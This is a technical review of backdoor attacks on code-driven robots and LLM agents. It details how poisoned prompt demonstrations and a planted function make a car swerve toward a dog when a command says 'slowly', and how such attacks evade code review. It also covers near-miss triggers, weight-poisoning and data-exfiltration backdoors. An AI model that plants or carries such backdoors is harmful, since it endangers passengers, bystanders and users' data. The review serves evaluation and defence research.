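# Approximate backdoor triggers in robots that run code written by language models

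## How a backdoor reaches a robot through generated code

Some robots carry out a spoken or typed command by running a short program that a language model writes for that task. A robot or software agent that works this way is called a code-driven agent. Nobody has to program it for each task in advance, but its behaviour depends on all the text given to the model along with the command, most of which the user may never see.

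A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a system. The system behaves normally until a certain word, object or state (the trigger) appears, then does what the attacker wants. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in code-driven agents by tampering with the examples from which a language model learns to write programs, and by adding one function to the agent's software.

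People giving orders to a robot do not know the attacker's chosen word, but they will often use something close to it, such as a synonym or a misspelling. These near matches are called approximate triggers, as are different pictures of the same kind of object. The 2024 study is the only one known so far to have tested approximate triggers directly on code-driven agents. Its main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, with side tests on Davinci-002 and an early Gemini. Newer models have since replaced all three.

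### From a sentence to a program

In *ProgPrompt*, Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) built an early code-driven agent for household tasks. Their prompt looks like the start of a Python file. It lists, in order, the actions the robot can perform (such as grab, open, put in and switch on), the objects in the room, and three finished programs for other chores: putting a wine glass in the kitchen cabinet, throwing away a lime and washing a mug. The prompt ends with the name of the new task, and the model completes the file.

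Given the instruction "put salmon in the microwave", the model writes a program with two stages. In the first, the robot checks whether it is close to the salmon, goes to find it if not, and grabs it. In the second, the robot checks that it is holding the salmon, that the microwave is near and that the door is open. It corrects any condition that isn't met, then puts the salmon inside. An interpreter (software that runs a program one instruction at a time) executes each action. In simulation, the checks use a record of the room's state.

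For their tests on a physical robot arm, Singh and colleagues left out the checks and reduced the list of actions to one, picking something up and putting it somewhere. The program named the objects in plain text, and an object detector (a vision model that finds named things in a camera image) matched each name to a place on the table. The word "banana" in such a program therefore refers to whatever the detector labels as a banana. In one sorting run, the system mistook a soup can for a bottle.

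In early tests with GPT-3 writing the programs, only 34% of runs in the main simulated home fully achieved their goal. None of the runs of a longer task, "microwave salmon", fully succeeded.

*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave generated code finer control over movement. For the command "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", the program uses a detector to locate the drawer handle and the vase. It then fills in a three-dimensional grid of the space in front of the robot, with high values at the handle and penalties around the vase. A motion planner searches for a good path through the grid and replans five times a second as the camera image changes. The code stays the same throughout each step of the task. GPT-4 wrote it, using 5 to 20 examples for each type of program.

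The third early system works on pictures and involves no robot. In Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), *Visual Programming*, GPT-3 turns a request such as "replace the red car with a blue car" into a list of steps, each of which calls one of twenty modules, such as a face detector or an image editor. GPT-3 writes the whole program without seeing the picture, so the picture's contents can affect the result only when the program runs. The attack described below depends on this gap between writing the program and running it. Liu and colleagues attacked all three systems (the third under its short name, VisProg), so their evidence comes from a mix of image software, simulated robots and real vehicles.

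Generated code is one of several ways to turn a language model's plan into robot actions. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, describes a translation stage that turns the plan into calls to existing robot functions, into Python scripts or into basic motor commands. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026), the test robot's model fills in a short form in JSON, a plain-text data format, with a forward speed, a turning rate and a duration instead of writing a program. For image tasks, *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) keeps VisProg's prompt and has a much newer model, DeepSeek-V3, write the programs. These examples show that researchers still have models write code, but not how many robots outside laboratories run freshly written code.

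### Learning from examples in the prompt

These systems all rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). In Gupta and Kembhavi's example, GPT-3 receives a prompt that pairs "good morning" with "bonjour" and "good day" with "bonne journée", followed by "good evening", and it produces "bonsoir". The model processes this prompt as it would any other text. Gupta and Kembhavi reserve the word "training" for learning that adjusts the weights.

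The examples in the prompt strongly influence the code the model writes, so whoever writes them influences every program generated from that prompt. In ProgPrompt's tests, "throw away apple" succeeded in every run, and one of the three examples in the prompt was throwing away a lime.

A little notation shows where an attacker can get in. Liu and colleagues write F for the model, T for the description of the task, (I₁, P₁) to (Iₙ, Pₙ) for the example pairs of instruction and program, and x for the user's command. In slightly simplified form, the model returns the program y that it rates most likely:

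y = arg max F(y | T, (I₁, P₁), …, (Iₙ, Pₙ), x)

The agent A then runs that program in its surroundings E and makes a decision, d = A(y, E). The user supplies only x. Someone who can alter a few of the example pairs can change the program, and someone who can put an object in the robot's surroundings can change what the program does.

Backdoor attacks predate robots that run generated code. In the standard attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds marked pictures to the training data and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing. The trained classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but gives the attacker's label whenever the mark appears. A poisoned demonstration applies the same idea to a prompt. It is an example that the attacker has altered so that its instruction contains a trigger word and its program contains an extra step the attacker wants. The prompt also contains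 clean examples, so the model learns the ordinary task along with the hidden rule that links the trigger word to the extra step.

### The contextual backdoor attack

Liu and colleagues call their method a contextual backdoor attack because it poisons the model's context, the text the model reads before answering. Their attacker cannot see inside the model and does not retrain it. The attacker may either feed poisoned demonstrations to a model that runs as an online service, or download a model, infect it and offer it again on a website that resembles the original.

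Neither route is fully worked out. Examples sent to an online service seem unlikely to reach another customer's requests unless the attacker also controls the software that assembles the prompts. The attack does not change the downloaded model's weights, so the infected copy would have to come packaged with a poisoned prompt. In both cases, the attacker is most plausibly a middleman who supplies a ready-made robot assistant with the examples already in its prompt.

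The poisoned demonstrations teach the model to call a particular function, so the attacker must also get that function onto the robot. In the threat model (the paper's account of what the attacker can do), the attacker adds it during a regular software update, with a harmless-sounding name and a plausible description. The paper's claim that its attack removes any need to manipulate the agent is hard to reconcile with this step. An attacker who can install code on a robot already has other ways to do damage, but the poisoned demonstrations add control over when the planted function runs, since it stays idle until the model writes a program that calls it.

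The attacker may, finally, place objects where the robot operates, such as a picture beside a road.

Liu and colleagues describe the poison as a very small portion of the examples, but in their standard experiment the model saw eight examples drawn from a pool in which half were poisoned. They used other language models to revise the wording of the examples over repeated rounds, while the weights of every model stayed fixed. The paper's "trained" trigger words are therefore the words that appeared in the poisoned demonstrations. In this report, a "trained trigger" likewise means the exact form that the attacker used when planting the backdoor, whether in example prompts or in training data. In the vehicle tests, the attacker's trigger words were "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully".

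A user of the infected system sees very little of this, because the generated program matches the command. Even someone who reads the code will probably notice nothing. Liu and colleagues gave five Python developers, each with three to five years' experience, twenty commands paired with the backdoored programs that VisProg's model had written for them. The developers flagged none of the programs. When they could also read the inside of the planted function, they caught 65% of the programs, after an average check of 15.4 minutes. This was a small test on image software, but it indicates why the backdoor is hard to spot. The harmful logic is inside the function, and the generated program contains only the function's name.

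### "Slowly", and a dog

In the paper's driving example, a passenger tells a car to go forward slowly and stop before the bus. The word "slowly" is the text trigger, the word that makes the model write defective code. The model writes a short loop that calls the function for slowing down until the camera finds a bus, then stops the car. The code looks normal because the passenger asked for slow driving and the function's name matches that request.

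The attacker wrote that function. It sets a low speed, but it also checks the camera for a dog, and if one is in view, it turns the car towards the dog and speeds up. The dog is the visual trigger, the object that sets off the code's harmful behaviour. The survey by Huang and colleagues retells the example with the command "stop in front of the bus", which leaves out "slowly", the word that causes the function to be called in the original.

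Harm therefore requires the model to write the call and the running program to detect the object. If the passenger says "slowly" and no dog appears, the car drives slowly, as asked. If a dog appears but nothing in the command led the model to write the call, the program never checks for dogs. The chance of harm is the chance that the model writes the call multiplied by the chance that the program then detects the object.

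Liu and colleagues call this dual-modality activation and present it as a way to make the attack harder to notice. It also matters for approximate triggers, because the two conditions are of different kinds.

The first is a learned response to language. The model has seen a few commands containing "slowly" followed by programs containing a certain call, and it responds to a new command according to how closely it resembles those examples. The system has no list of forbidden words and no rule for how close the resemblance must be, so only testing can show whether "slower" or "slwoly" would also trigger the call. At least in the driving case, a model without the backdoor that had information about the car's slow-down function might also call it for many polite requests for less speed, so some of the response to near-synonyms could come from ordinary competence at following instructions.

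The second condition is an explicit test in the code. The function uses the detector to check for a dog and acts on the result. The language model is not involved at this point because it has already written the program. Any dog or picture of a dog meets the condition if the detector reports it as a dog. If distance or a bad angle keeps the detector from recognising it, the function slows the car. The visual trigger has the same limits as the detector, which the attacker need not have built or modified. In the driving example, the visible program looks for the bus with the same camera software that the hidden function uses to look for the dog.

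The model checks the first condition once, when the command arrives, while the program checks the second repeatedly for as long as the loop runs. A dog that wanders into view late therefore still satisfies the second condition.

This division applies to the design that Liu and colleagues tested most, in which the agent takes a harmful action when it sees an object. They also describe planted code with other goals, such as shutting the robot down, sending images of people's faces to the attacker or wasting computing power. In their example of wasted computing power, the extra step runs as soon as the program reaches it, without waiting for an object, so whether the defect affects the user depends only on how the model responds to language.

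### Backdoors in prompts and backdoors in weights

In most later work on robots, the attacker plants the backdoor in the model's weights instead. The attacker prepares poisoned training data, fine-tunes a model on it (continues its training on a narrower task) and passes the model on. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuning as a way to put backdoors into language models that make decisions for physical systems. According to the 2026 survey, the triggers in that study include rare words and whole scenes.

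Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested a backdoor in which the attacker distributes a poisoned adapter, a small set of extra weights that a robot builder loads on top of an open model. Training the adapter took roughly 500 clean samples and 300 poisoned ones. The poisoned samples taught the model to order a left turn whenever a user's command contained the phrase "robot car", whatever else the user had asked for. Across four models with seven to nine billion weights, the attack succeeded in 83% of trials on average. The robot took JSON commands, so this is not evidence about code-driven agents, and the trigger did not depend on what the robot saw.

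Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tried poisoning an earlier stage, in which the model described the next movement in plain English before converting it into JSON. The trigger changed the English sentence but did not reliably change what the robot did, because the model could still produce JSON that matched the user's original command. A backdoor works only if its effect carries through every step between the model's text and the robot's movement. The contextual attack has an advantage here because its poisoned demonstrations tie the trigger directly to program code, which the agent runs as written.

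A backdoor in a prompt lasts only as long as the poisoned demonstrations stay there. Once they are removed, the same model writes clean programs, although the planted function may still be in the robot's software. The effect might fade even with the demonstrations in place. According to the survey, nobody has properly studied whether such backdoors keep working over long conversations, as other text accumulates around the examples. A backdoor in the weights is present in every copy of the model, whatever the prompt, and according to the survey it is difficult to remove without costly retraining or targeted unlearning (further training to erase one specific behaviour).

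In the contextual attack, the model infers the trigger rule from a handful of examples each time it reads the prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself using hundreds of examples. The two methods may well differ in how much they tolerate a synonym or a typing error in the trigger, so a result from a fine-tuned model is at best indirect evidence about the contextual attack.

The gap is wider for visual triggers. *BEAT*, a method for planting backdoors in agents that run on vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text), uses objects in the scene as triggers. Such an agent perceives, reasons and plans directly from the image, so the model itself has to learn what the trigger object looks like from many viewpoints and in different lighting. In Liu and colleagues' agents, a ready-made detector and one line of code recognize the object instead. Weight-based attacks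 can therefore provide some evidence of how far a learned response to words might generalize, but very little evidence of which dogs would trigger the backdoor in the car.

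## What counts as an approximate trigger, and how activation is measured

Approximate triggers can resemble the trained trigger in unrelated ways, such as spelling or meaning. If the trained trigger is "slowly", a passenger might type "sloly" or say "take your time", and the backdoor might activate on only one of them.

A backdoor that fires on most synonyms of its trigger may be responding to the trigger's meaning, or it may fire on most commands. To tell which, researchers also have to test inputs unrelated to the trigger.

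### Five kinds of approximation

A near spelling differs from the trained trigger by a letter or two. Language models process text as tokens (short chunks of letters, each with its own number), so a change that looks trivial to a person, such as one missing letter, can split a word into quite different chunks.

A word is near in meaning to another if it can be used to make roughly the same request, as "slower" can for "slowly". How near the two words are depends on the task. "Carefully" is close to "slowly" when a car is following another car, but much less close when someone asks a robot to check the date on the milk.

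A fragment is a piece of a longer trigger, and it can be smaller than a word. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" is split into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of backdoored add-ons for image generators, separates fragments from "neighboring" tokens, which resemble the trigger in meaning, spelling or word form but are not part of it. Most of the fragments and most of the neighbours could set off the backdoor. Those add-ons change a model's weights, so the result is weak evidence about code-driven agents, but the distinction is useful for any text trigger.

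With objects, an approximate trigger can be another member of the same category, such as a terrier when the attacker had a labrador in mind. It can also be the same object seen under other conditions, such as from farther away, from behind or at dusk. A researcher can test the first kind by changing the object while keeping the camera fixed, and the second by changing the view of the same object. In the full-size car experiment by Liu and colleagues, the camera software recognized the same picture in eight of ten runs, and they attributed the two misses to distance and angle. Because every run used the same picture, the results don't show whether the software would recognize other dogs.

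These kinds of approximate trigger overlap. "Slow" is a fragment of the trigger "slowly", and it is also close to it in spelling and meaning, so a backdoor that fires on "slow" could be responding to any of these similarities. Words that resemble the trigger in only one way show more clearly which similarity activates the backdoor.

### Planted sets and backdoors that fire on almost anything

An attacker can plant several triggers. Liu and colleagues did this throughout their main experiments, because a user might never say one particular word. They used "put", "give" and "set" for the household robot, and "yellow", "red" and "orange" for the robot arm and the image software. They chose words that lie close together in an embedding, a numerical representation in which texts of similar meaning tend to sit near each other. In the vehicle tests, "gradually" was itself a trained trigger, even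 though it looks like a synonym of "slowly". *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) specifically studies planting multiple triggers, with trigger phrases inserted into 3% of a model's fine-tuning examples. Whether a word counts as an approximate trigger therefore depends on which words the attacker planted, so deciding requires the full list of trained triggers.

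At the other extreme, some backdoors barely depend on the trigger. *BEAT* reports that when vision-language agents were fine-tuned on an ordinary mixture of clean and poisoned examples, the backdoor fired on up to 80% of inputs with no trigger object in view. Such an agent would also fire on most approximate triggers, so it would score high on a test of them even though their resemblance to the real trigger played no part.

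### Some hard cases

"Lowly" is spelled almost like "slowly" but has a very different meaning, so it counts as an approximate trigger of the spelling kind. However, "Go forward lowly" makes so little sense that a capable model will probably read "lowly" as a typing error and respond to the meaning of "slowly". "Stop beside the lowly shed" would be a better test of spelling because "lowly" makes sense there. Liu and colleagues include "lowly" in their set of misspellings but report only an average for the set.

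"Take your time" is a stricter test of meaning than "slower" because it shares no word with "slowly". If it activates the backdoor, spelling and shared tokens cannot be the reason. But it is also a polite request to slow down, and a model without the backdoor might well respond in the same way.

"Do not go slowly" contains the exact trained trigger, so it isn't an approximate trigger, but it is a useful test because it means the opposite. A backdoor tied to the word "slowly" should fire on it, while one tied to the request for low speed should not. The command should be counted separately from ordinary triggered commands, because combining them would obscure this difference.

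A printed picture of a dog is harder to classify. A person would see it as an imitation, but the planted function in the driving example treats it the same as a live dog if the detector labels it a dog. The visual trigger in the paper's own vehicle tests appears to have been a printed picture, A4 size (210 by 297 millimetres) for the full-size car, so for that backdoor the live dog is the untested variant. For agents like those in *BEAT*, whose models have learned the trigger object from many camera views, a flat picture would be a real approximation, and only a test could show whether it works.

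### Three rates and what each is a share of

Attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger present in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. An early study, *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), illustrates the usual procedure. The researchers inserted each trigger sentence into test reviews to make 300 triggered examples, then counted how many the classifier moved from "negative" to "positive".

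False activation rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the backdoor activates. Clean accuracy is how well the system does its ordinary task when no trigger is present.

High clean accuracy in a code-driven agent is weak evidence that false activations are rare. The model may write the planted call into a program when nobody has said the trigger word, and if the trigger object never appears, the robot finishes its job as usual. This happened in robot-arm tests by Liu and colleagues, who compared their own attack with an adapted version of ICLAttack, an earlier prompt-poisoning method built for text classification. The adapted ICLAttack produced backdoored programs for 50% of commands without a trigger word, yet the arm's clean accuracy was 60.0%, against 66.7% with no attack.

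The names of these measures also vary between papers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a language model switch from English to German. Their "clean accuracy" is the percentage of outputs generated without the trigger in which the model does not switch. This equals 100% minus the false activation rate and does not measure the quality of the English.

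In the contextual backdoor study, Liu and colleagues measure three rates under different conditions and at different points in the process. For attack success rate, they count the cases in which the agent misbehaves when the trigger word is in the command and the trigger object is in the scene. For false activation rate, which they call False-ASR, they count the backdoored programs generated when the trigger word is absent, whether or not those programs would cause misbehavior. They measure clean accuracy with both the word and the object absent. A fair comparison between attack success and false activation would count the same event for both.

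### The origin of the false-triggering measure

*Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of how text classifiers respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger. Researchers had previously mostly reported attack success and clean accuracy, neither of which would reveal a backdoor that ordinary users kept setting off by accident.

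One demonstration of the problem used a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The trigger was a 14-word sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence worked on 96.0% of reviews. A shortened version that mentioned only the friends worked on 94.4%, one that mentioned only last weekend on 92.7%, and one that mentioned only the cinema on 39.6%. In a classifier with no backdoor, the same sentences worked on between 5.8% and 6.9% of reviews. Many ordinary reviewers write that they saw a film last weekend, so they would set off this backdoor by accident and it would soon be discovered.

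Their measure, the false triggered rate, works as follows. Let S be a word or phrase that is not the true trigger. Add S to every test input that does not already belong to the attacker's target class, and count how many the model then puts there:

FTR(S) = inputs moved to the target class after adding S / all inputs outside the target class

For a whole trigger T, the rate is the average of FTR(S) over the fragments of T that people would plausibly write. In practice, Yang and colleagues used five fragments for each trigger sentence. They added each fragment to all the eligible inputs instead of looking for inputs that already contained it, because natural examples would be few and each fragment would be tested on different texts.

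Across five collections of reviews and social media posts, the average false triggered rate for sentence triggers ranged from 55% to 99%. Yang and colleagues trained other classifiers with extra examples that contained only some of the trigger words and carried the correct label. The rate fell to between 4% and 10%, while the complete trigger still succeeded at least 95% of the time. A backdoor's tolerance for near misses therefore depends on how the attacker trains it, at least when the attacker can change the model's weights.

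Souly and colleagues measure the opposite, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs containing a similar-looking but different trigger on which the backdoor stays off. It remained high in the poisoned models they plotted, so some backdoors are not activated by close imitations of their trigger.

In both of these papers, a response to a near miss counts against the attacker. Liu and colleagues count it in the attacker's favour, because it gives users more ways to set off the backdoor without knowing the trigger word. The first view suits an attacker who types the trigger personally and so wants only the exact word to work, while the second suits one who waits for a stranger to say it and so wants near misses to work too.

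### Selectivity

Suppose two backdoors, A and B, both fire on 80% of synonyms of the trained trigger, but A fires on only 5% of unrelated words and B on 70%. The synonym test alone can't distinguish A, which responds to something about the trigger, from B, which fires on most words.

Selectivity is how much more often a backdoor fires on the trigger and its variants than on unrelated inputs. The simplest version is a subtraction:

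selectivity = activation rate on variants − activation rate on unrelated inputs

This gives 75 percentage points for A and 10 for B. Dividing instead gives 16 for A and about 1.1 for B, but the ratio is unstable when false activations are rare. If the researchers tried 20 unrelated words, A's 5% comes from a single word. One more accidental activation would halve the ratio to 8 but lower the difference only to 70.

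The effect on a user depends on how common the variants are. If 100 of 1,000 commands contain a synonym of the trigger, both backdoors fire on 80 of them. On the other 900 commands, A fires 45 times and B fires 630 times. Synonyms therefore account for about 64% of A's activations but only 11% of B's, and an engineer reading B's logs would struggle to guess that a trigger word existed.

Real attacks can look much like B. The table compares Liu and colleagues' results for their own method with their results for ICLAttack, both on trained trigger words. The differences are calculated from their figures.

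| System | Method | Attack success with trigger (%) | Backdoored code without trigger word (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot, simulated | Contextual attack | 82.5 | 7.5 | 75.0 |
| Household robot, simulated | ICLAttack | 62.5 | 40.0 | 22.5 |
| Robot arm, simulated | Contextual attack | 83.3 | 6.7 | 76.6 |
| Robot arm, simulated | ICLAttack | 66.7 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Questions about image pairs | Contextual attack | 90.5 | 9.5 | 81.0 |
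| Questions about image pairs | ICLAttack | 67.2 | 56.0 | 11.2 |

On the image questions, the model wrote backdoored code for 56.0% of commands with no trigger word, so the 67.2% success rate is weak evidence of a working backdoor. The contextual attack is far more selective. The differences between the attack success and false activation rates probably understate how strongly the model responded to the trigger words, because attack success also requires the program to detect the object, while false activation counts code alone.

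These figures cover the words the attacker planted. They don't establish selectivity for synonyms or misspellings, which would need a separate comparison on the same robot and task. The figures also change with the model and the prompt. In a side test on the image questions, Gemini had both the highest attack success rate, 94.3%, and the highest false activation rate, 19.0%. Both rates rose when Liu and colleagues increased the share of poisoned demonstrations.

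### Controls for a sound test

The variants must be held out, meaning that the attacker did not use them to plant the backdoor. This needs checking even in a published paper. For example, Liu and colleagues name "tardily" as a planted trigger word when they describe their method, but treat it as an unseen word in their robot test.

Unrelated words used as controls should take the same place in the sentence as the trigger. For "slowly", a suitable control is another adverb, such as "cheerfully". Without such a control, researchers can't rule out that the model adds the planted call whenever a command has an adverb in it.

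Opposites are a harder test, because "quickly" appears in much the same sentences as "slowly" and both describe speed. A backdoor that fires equally often on "quickly" and "slower" is responding to mentions of speed in general. Negations such as "do not go slowly" test whether the backdoor responds to the word or the request, because they contain "slowly" without asking the robot to move slowly. Liu and colleagues tested misspellings and synonyms but report no results for unrelated words, opposites or negations.

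A model without the backdoor should be tested on the same inputs. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed subtracting a clean model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's. They studied text classifiers with triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, and found that the planted trigger was not the main reason for the high success rates reported in earlier work. For the car, the clean model would have clean demonstrations and the same available functions, including the one for slowing down. If that model also calls the function in response to "take your time", the call is a normal response to the phrase, although it would still run the attacker's code.

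Physical tests also need a baseline of this sort, because robots fail even when no attack is triggered. In the small-vehicle experiments, Liu and colleagues gave commands containing trigger words with no trigger object present, and the vehicles failed in 20% to 25% of runs by leaving the lane, hitting the car in front or parking badly. With the object present, the attack success rates were 90% to 100%. The gap is large, but some of the failures counted as successful attacks might have happened even without the object.

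For visual triggers, *BEAT* includes a good example of a control. It replays the same actions in the same simulated scene with the trigger object removed, so that the two camera images differ only in the object. *BEAT* uses these pairs to train the backdoor to be more precise, but they would work equally well for testing a backdoor.

In some studies, researchers train the model to treat certain near misses, called decoys, as harmless. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording, so that a detection method can't pass just by detecting the shared part. Because the model is trained on these decoys, they can't show whether the backdoor activates on near misses absent from its training, such as a user's synonyms and typing errors.

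Evaluations of code-driven agents need separate scores for writing the code and running it, because the attack succeeds only if both of its conditions are met. If g is the share of commands for which the model writes the planted call, and v is the share of those programs that misbehave when the object is present, the attack success rate is g × v.

A success rate of 72% could mean that the model wrote the call in 90% of runs and the detector found the object in 80% of those, or the reverse. This matters when researchers compare "slowly" with "sloly", because a misspelling can change only how often the model writes the call. If the detector found the object less often in the runs with the misspelling, perhaps because the vehicle took a different path past the picture, the misspelling will appear to weaken the backdoor when it did not. In the full-size car test, eight of ten runs ended in a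 collision, and Liu and colleagues traced both failures to the camera, which is consistent with the model having written the call all ten times.

### Longer triggers in a tool-using agent

The clearest measurements of how trigger length affects reliability and false activation come from software agents. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) fine-tuned three open models of roughly 7, 12 and 20 billion weights so that certain combinations of words would make them look up stored information about the user and send it to an outside server. Each combination had one to five words, which all had to appear in the user's question, in any order. The results bear only indirectly on the contextual attack, because these agents call ready-made tools instead of writing programs and their backdoor is in the weights.

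Zhang and Pei tested each configuration on 1,000 questions containing the trigger and 5,000 general questions. With one-word triggers, the attack succeeded 94.3–96.6% of the time, depending on the model and the subject area, and the false activation rate was 0.8–1.2%. With five words, success rose to 97.9–98.8% and false activation fell to 0.1%. Most of that fall came with the second word, which cut the rate to 0.2% or 0.3%. In 5,000 general questions, this reduced false activations from about 40–60 to about 10–15.

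Both measures improved as the triggers grew longer, although the paper presents trigger length as a trade-off. If longer triggers have a drawback for the attacker, it is that people are less likely to use five particular words in one question than to use one of them. Neither measure reflects this. Attack success rate leaves it out because it counts only the questions that contain the whole trigger.

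The false activation figures call for caution because they come from general questions, which are an easy test for a trigger built from specialist vocabulary. One of the medical triggers combined "memory" and "care", and a harder test would be a question from a worried relative that mentions memory but not care. Zhang and Pei report no rate for such partial matches, which produced the high false triggered rates that Yang and colleagues found. It is also unclear whether each model learned triggers of a single length or of all five. If a model learned all five, a question containing a three-word trigger might also contain a planted one-word trigger, and that alone could make the success rate rise with trigger length.

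A trade-off does appear in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), which splits the trigger between parts of a prompt and trains the model to behave normally when only some of the pieces are present. When the researchers raised the share of poisoned training data from 3% to 5% in one experiment with a seven-billion-weight model, false triggering on partial matches fell from about 2% to about 1%, but success on the complete trigger also fell, from 94.47% to 76.70%. They suggest that the model had learned too strongly from the harmless partial examples and had begun to treat the trigger words themselves as a sign to behave normally. They describe such cases as exceptions that occur only when the share of poisoned data is low.

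## Misspellings and synonyms in the command

Liu and colleagues ran the only direct test of approximate trigger words on a code-driven agent. They used a Jetbot, a small open-source car built around an Nvidia computer, which had to keep to its lane on an indoor model road at about 1 km/h. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the car's programs from a prompt in which half the examples were poisoned. The trained trigger words were "slowly", "gradually" and "carefully", and the visual trigger was a picture of a dog outside the lanes.

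The researchers tested misspellings by replacing "slowly" in the command with "slow", "slo", "sloly" or "lowly", which they treat as a user's typing mistakes. The attack succeeded in 83% of these runs on average. They don't report a success rate for any individual spelling.

To find words close in meaning, they compared embeddings from Vicuna-7B, an open language model. This produced two words, "tardily" and "slower", which they describe as unseen and tested alongside the trained words.

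| Word in the command | Trained trigger? | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger word | – | 76.7 | – |
| "slowly" | Yes | 80 | 100 |
| "gradually" | Yes | 75 | 95 |
| "carefully" | Yes | 75 | 90 |
| "tardily" | Described as unseen | 65 | 75 |
| "slower" | No | 75 | 85 |

The table measures clean accuracy for each word in runs where the command contains the word but there is no picture, while the main experiments measure it with neither the word nor the picture.

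Attack success averages 95% for the three trained words and 80% for the other two. Liu and colleagues report an average of 89% across all five words, which overstates how well the approximate triggers worked. Still, if the results are taken at face value, a passenger who says "slower" is almost as exposed to the attack as one who says "carefully".

### How much 20 runs can show

Liu and colleagues don't say how many runs each figure is based on. They ran their other Jetbot trials 20 times each, and every figure for a single word is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs. If they ran each word 20 times, the attack succeeded in 15 runs with "tardily", 17 with "slower" and 20 with "slowly".

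A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that would fit such a count. The Wilson interval is a version that copes well with small samples and with rates near 100%. If p is the observed share, n the number of runs and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 20 runs, z²/2n is 0.096, z²/4n² is 0.0024 and the divisor is 1.192. For "tardily", p is 0.75, which gives:

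(0.75 + 0.096 ± 1.96√(0.0094 + 0.0024)) / 1.192 = 0.71 ± 0.18

The underlying rate could therefore be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. For "slowly", p is 1 and the term p(1 − p) disappears:

(1 + 0.096 ± 1.96√0.0024) / 1.192 = 0.92 ± 0.08

That is about 84% to 100%. The same calculation for "slower" gives about 64% to 95%, which includes the observed rates of two of the three trained words.

Grouping the words gives firmer evidence. The attack would have succeeded in 57 of 60 runs with trained words and 32 of 40 with the other two. If wording made no difference, a gap at least this unlikely would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time, by Fisher's exact test (a standard test for comparing small counts). If all 100 runs were comparable, the backdoor probably works less often on words outside its training set.

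It isn't clear that all the trigger words were tested on the same task. The clean accuracy figures and attack success rates for the three trained words are identical to those that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for three separate driving tasks. There, "slowly" is the trigger for lane keeping, "carefully" for following another car without hitting it, and "gradually" for parking. The 76.7% for commands with no trigger word is also exactly the average of the three clean accuracy figures. This could be a coincidence, since results in steps of 5% will often repeat. But if Liu and colleagues reused those results, only "slowly" shares a task with the two new words, and the figures for "gradually" and "carefully" are little evidence of how wording affects lane keeping.

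The body of the paper also does not state whether GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a new program for every run. If it wrote one program per word and the car ran that program 20 times, a rate of 75% would reflect the camera and motors far more than the model's response to "tardily". For a question about language, the sample size would then be one program. Separate scores for writing the code and running it would have resolved this.

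All the runs with a given word probably used the same sentence. The lane-keeping command in the earlier trials was "Turn right and pass the traffic light slowly". The results don't show whether "slower" would work as well at the start of a sentence, or in a request that also mentions a parking space and a pedestrian.

### When the car fails by itself

When the command contained "tardily" and no picture was in place, the car failed 35% of the time, so ordinary failures may account for part of the 75% attack success rate.

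Suppose every failure counted as a success, whatever its cause, and that the backdoor and ordinary failures struck independently. If a is the share of runs in which the backdoor really took control, the observed rate would be:

0.75 = a + (1 − a) × 0.35

Solving this gives a = 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. Without assuming independence, the share could be anywhere from 40%, if the backdoor activated only in runs that would otherwise have succeeded, to the full 75%.

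The same correction leaves "slowly" at 100%, lowers "slower" from 85% to 80%, and puts "gradually" at 93% and "carefully" at 87%. It affects "tardily" most because the car drove worst with that word, and this widens the gap between "tardily" and the trained words.

Liu and colleagues don't explain how they distinguished attacks from ordinary failures on the Jetbot. The two might look alike in lane keeping, where the ordinary failure was leaving the lane. The picture stood outside the lanes, so a car that steered towards it would also have left the lane.

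Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the planted function shut the Jetbot down, which nobody would confuse with bad driving. In the same three driving tasks, this attack succeeded in 82% of 60 runs, compared with an average of 95% when the aim was a driving failure. Ordinary failures could explain only part of that difference, because removing them lowers the 95% to about 93%. Changing what the planted function did made nearly as much difference as changing the word in the command.

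It is also unclear why the car drove badly with "tardily". It failed in seven of 20 runs, against four with "slowly", and the difference could easily be chance. The word may also have confused the model, because in everyday English "tardily" means late more often than slow, and a command to pass a traffic light tardily is odd. Some of the driving failures may have come from bad code. Liu and colleagues found that the model occasionally wrote programs with faults such as endless loops, whether or not the prompt contained poison.

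### Which words were really new

"Tardily" may not have been new to the model, because Liu and colleagues list it elsewhere as a planted trigger. That list is probably just an illustration, since their more specific settings for the Jetbot trials include only the other three words. If they did plant "tardily", its 75% is the worst result for a trained word, and "slower" is the only near-synonym in the test that the model had not seen.

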